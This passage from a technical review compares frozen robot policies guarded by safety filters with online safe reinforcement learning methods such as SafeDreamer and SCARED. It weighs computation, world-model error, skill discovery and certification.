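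In one test, the agent moves through a grid of 81 squares, 25 of which contain obstacles. It can see only its own position, so it discovers an obstacle by stepping on it, which incurs a cost of 1. During training, obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre, but in the tests they were mostly near the edge. Reward rose and cost fell over successive attempts, both in this test and in simulations of moving robots. Nearly all attempts stayed within the budget, and a larger budget led to more reward. Two methods that adapted by updating their weights did not respond to the budget in this way.

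Moeini and colleagues prove that when training converges under idealised conditions, the resulting policy meets the limits. The proof doesn't guarantee that the policy will also meet them on tasks that differ from its training tasks.

Like a filtered policy, SCARED needs no weight updates at deployment, but it learns from costs it has already incurred. A cost budget of 5 could mean five broken glasses, whereas a filter with an accurate world model could reject the first dangerous reach. Giving an existing VLA a longer history also isn't enough to make it adapt as SCARED does, because the policy has to learn during training how to use that history.

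### Computation, model error and reliability

These papers compare learning methods with one another, not with a frozen policy behind a filter, so the comparison has to be indirect.

| | Frozen policy with a filter | Online safe reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Rollouts at most or all decisions | Training alongside real interaction; a single policy query per decision afterwards, unless the system also plans |
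| Real interaction | Recordings to train the world model | Often hundreds of thousands of steps or more |
| Model error | Can lead to a wrong choice at any decision | New experience can correct it, but it can also shape the policy |
| New behaviour | Only what the candidates and fallbacks contain | The policy can learn new skills |
| Testing | The system stays the same between releases | Every update changes the system |

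Online learning doesn't always remove the computation at deployment. SafeDreamer's planning version predicts 45,000 steps for each decision (500 sequences of 15 steps, repeated six times), while a filter that rolls out 16 candidates for ten steps predicts 160. The SafeDreamer version that uses imagined rollouts only in training needs none at deployment. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian don't need them either. Their main burden is robot time, since ten million steps at 15 actions per second take 185 hours.

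World-model errors affect online learning too. When Cao and colleagues trained only on safe recordings, the world model learned to predict zero safety cost everywhere, and the policy earned high rewards but often broke the safety limits. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy can keep such biases after it stops using the model, which can also happen with fine-tuning in imagination.

Real experience can correct such errors. A car that keeps driving through a slippery zone collects the data its world model lacked, though it may crash several times first. However, in one of Cao and colleagues' tests, the task stayed the same but the hazards and goals looked completely different, and the robot struggled even after fine-tuning. A team with a frozen policy can also retrain its world model on new recordings, but online learning updates the policy as well.

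That change can produce skills that a search doesn't find. In SafeDreamer's box-pushing task, the best strategy was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box. The version that trained its policy in imagination learned to do this, while the planning versions had difficulty finding it. Selecting among a frozen policy's samples wouldn't find the movement if the policy never proposed it.

Online learning is harder to certify, because the count of clean test episodes restarts with every change to the policy. Cao and colleagues' arm updates its policy after every run, so its count would never exceed one. A team can solve this by letting the robot learn where accidents do little harm, then freezing the policy and testing it before deployment.

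A safety filter can also stay active while the robot learns, as in Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum simulation. This makes exploration safer if the filter's model is accurate in the states the learner explores. But the team has to keep recalibrating the filter as the policy changes. An overly cautious filter may also block attempts that would have taught the policy the new skill.
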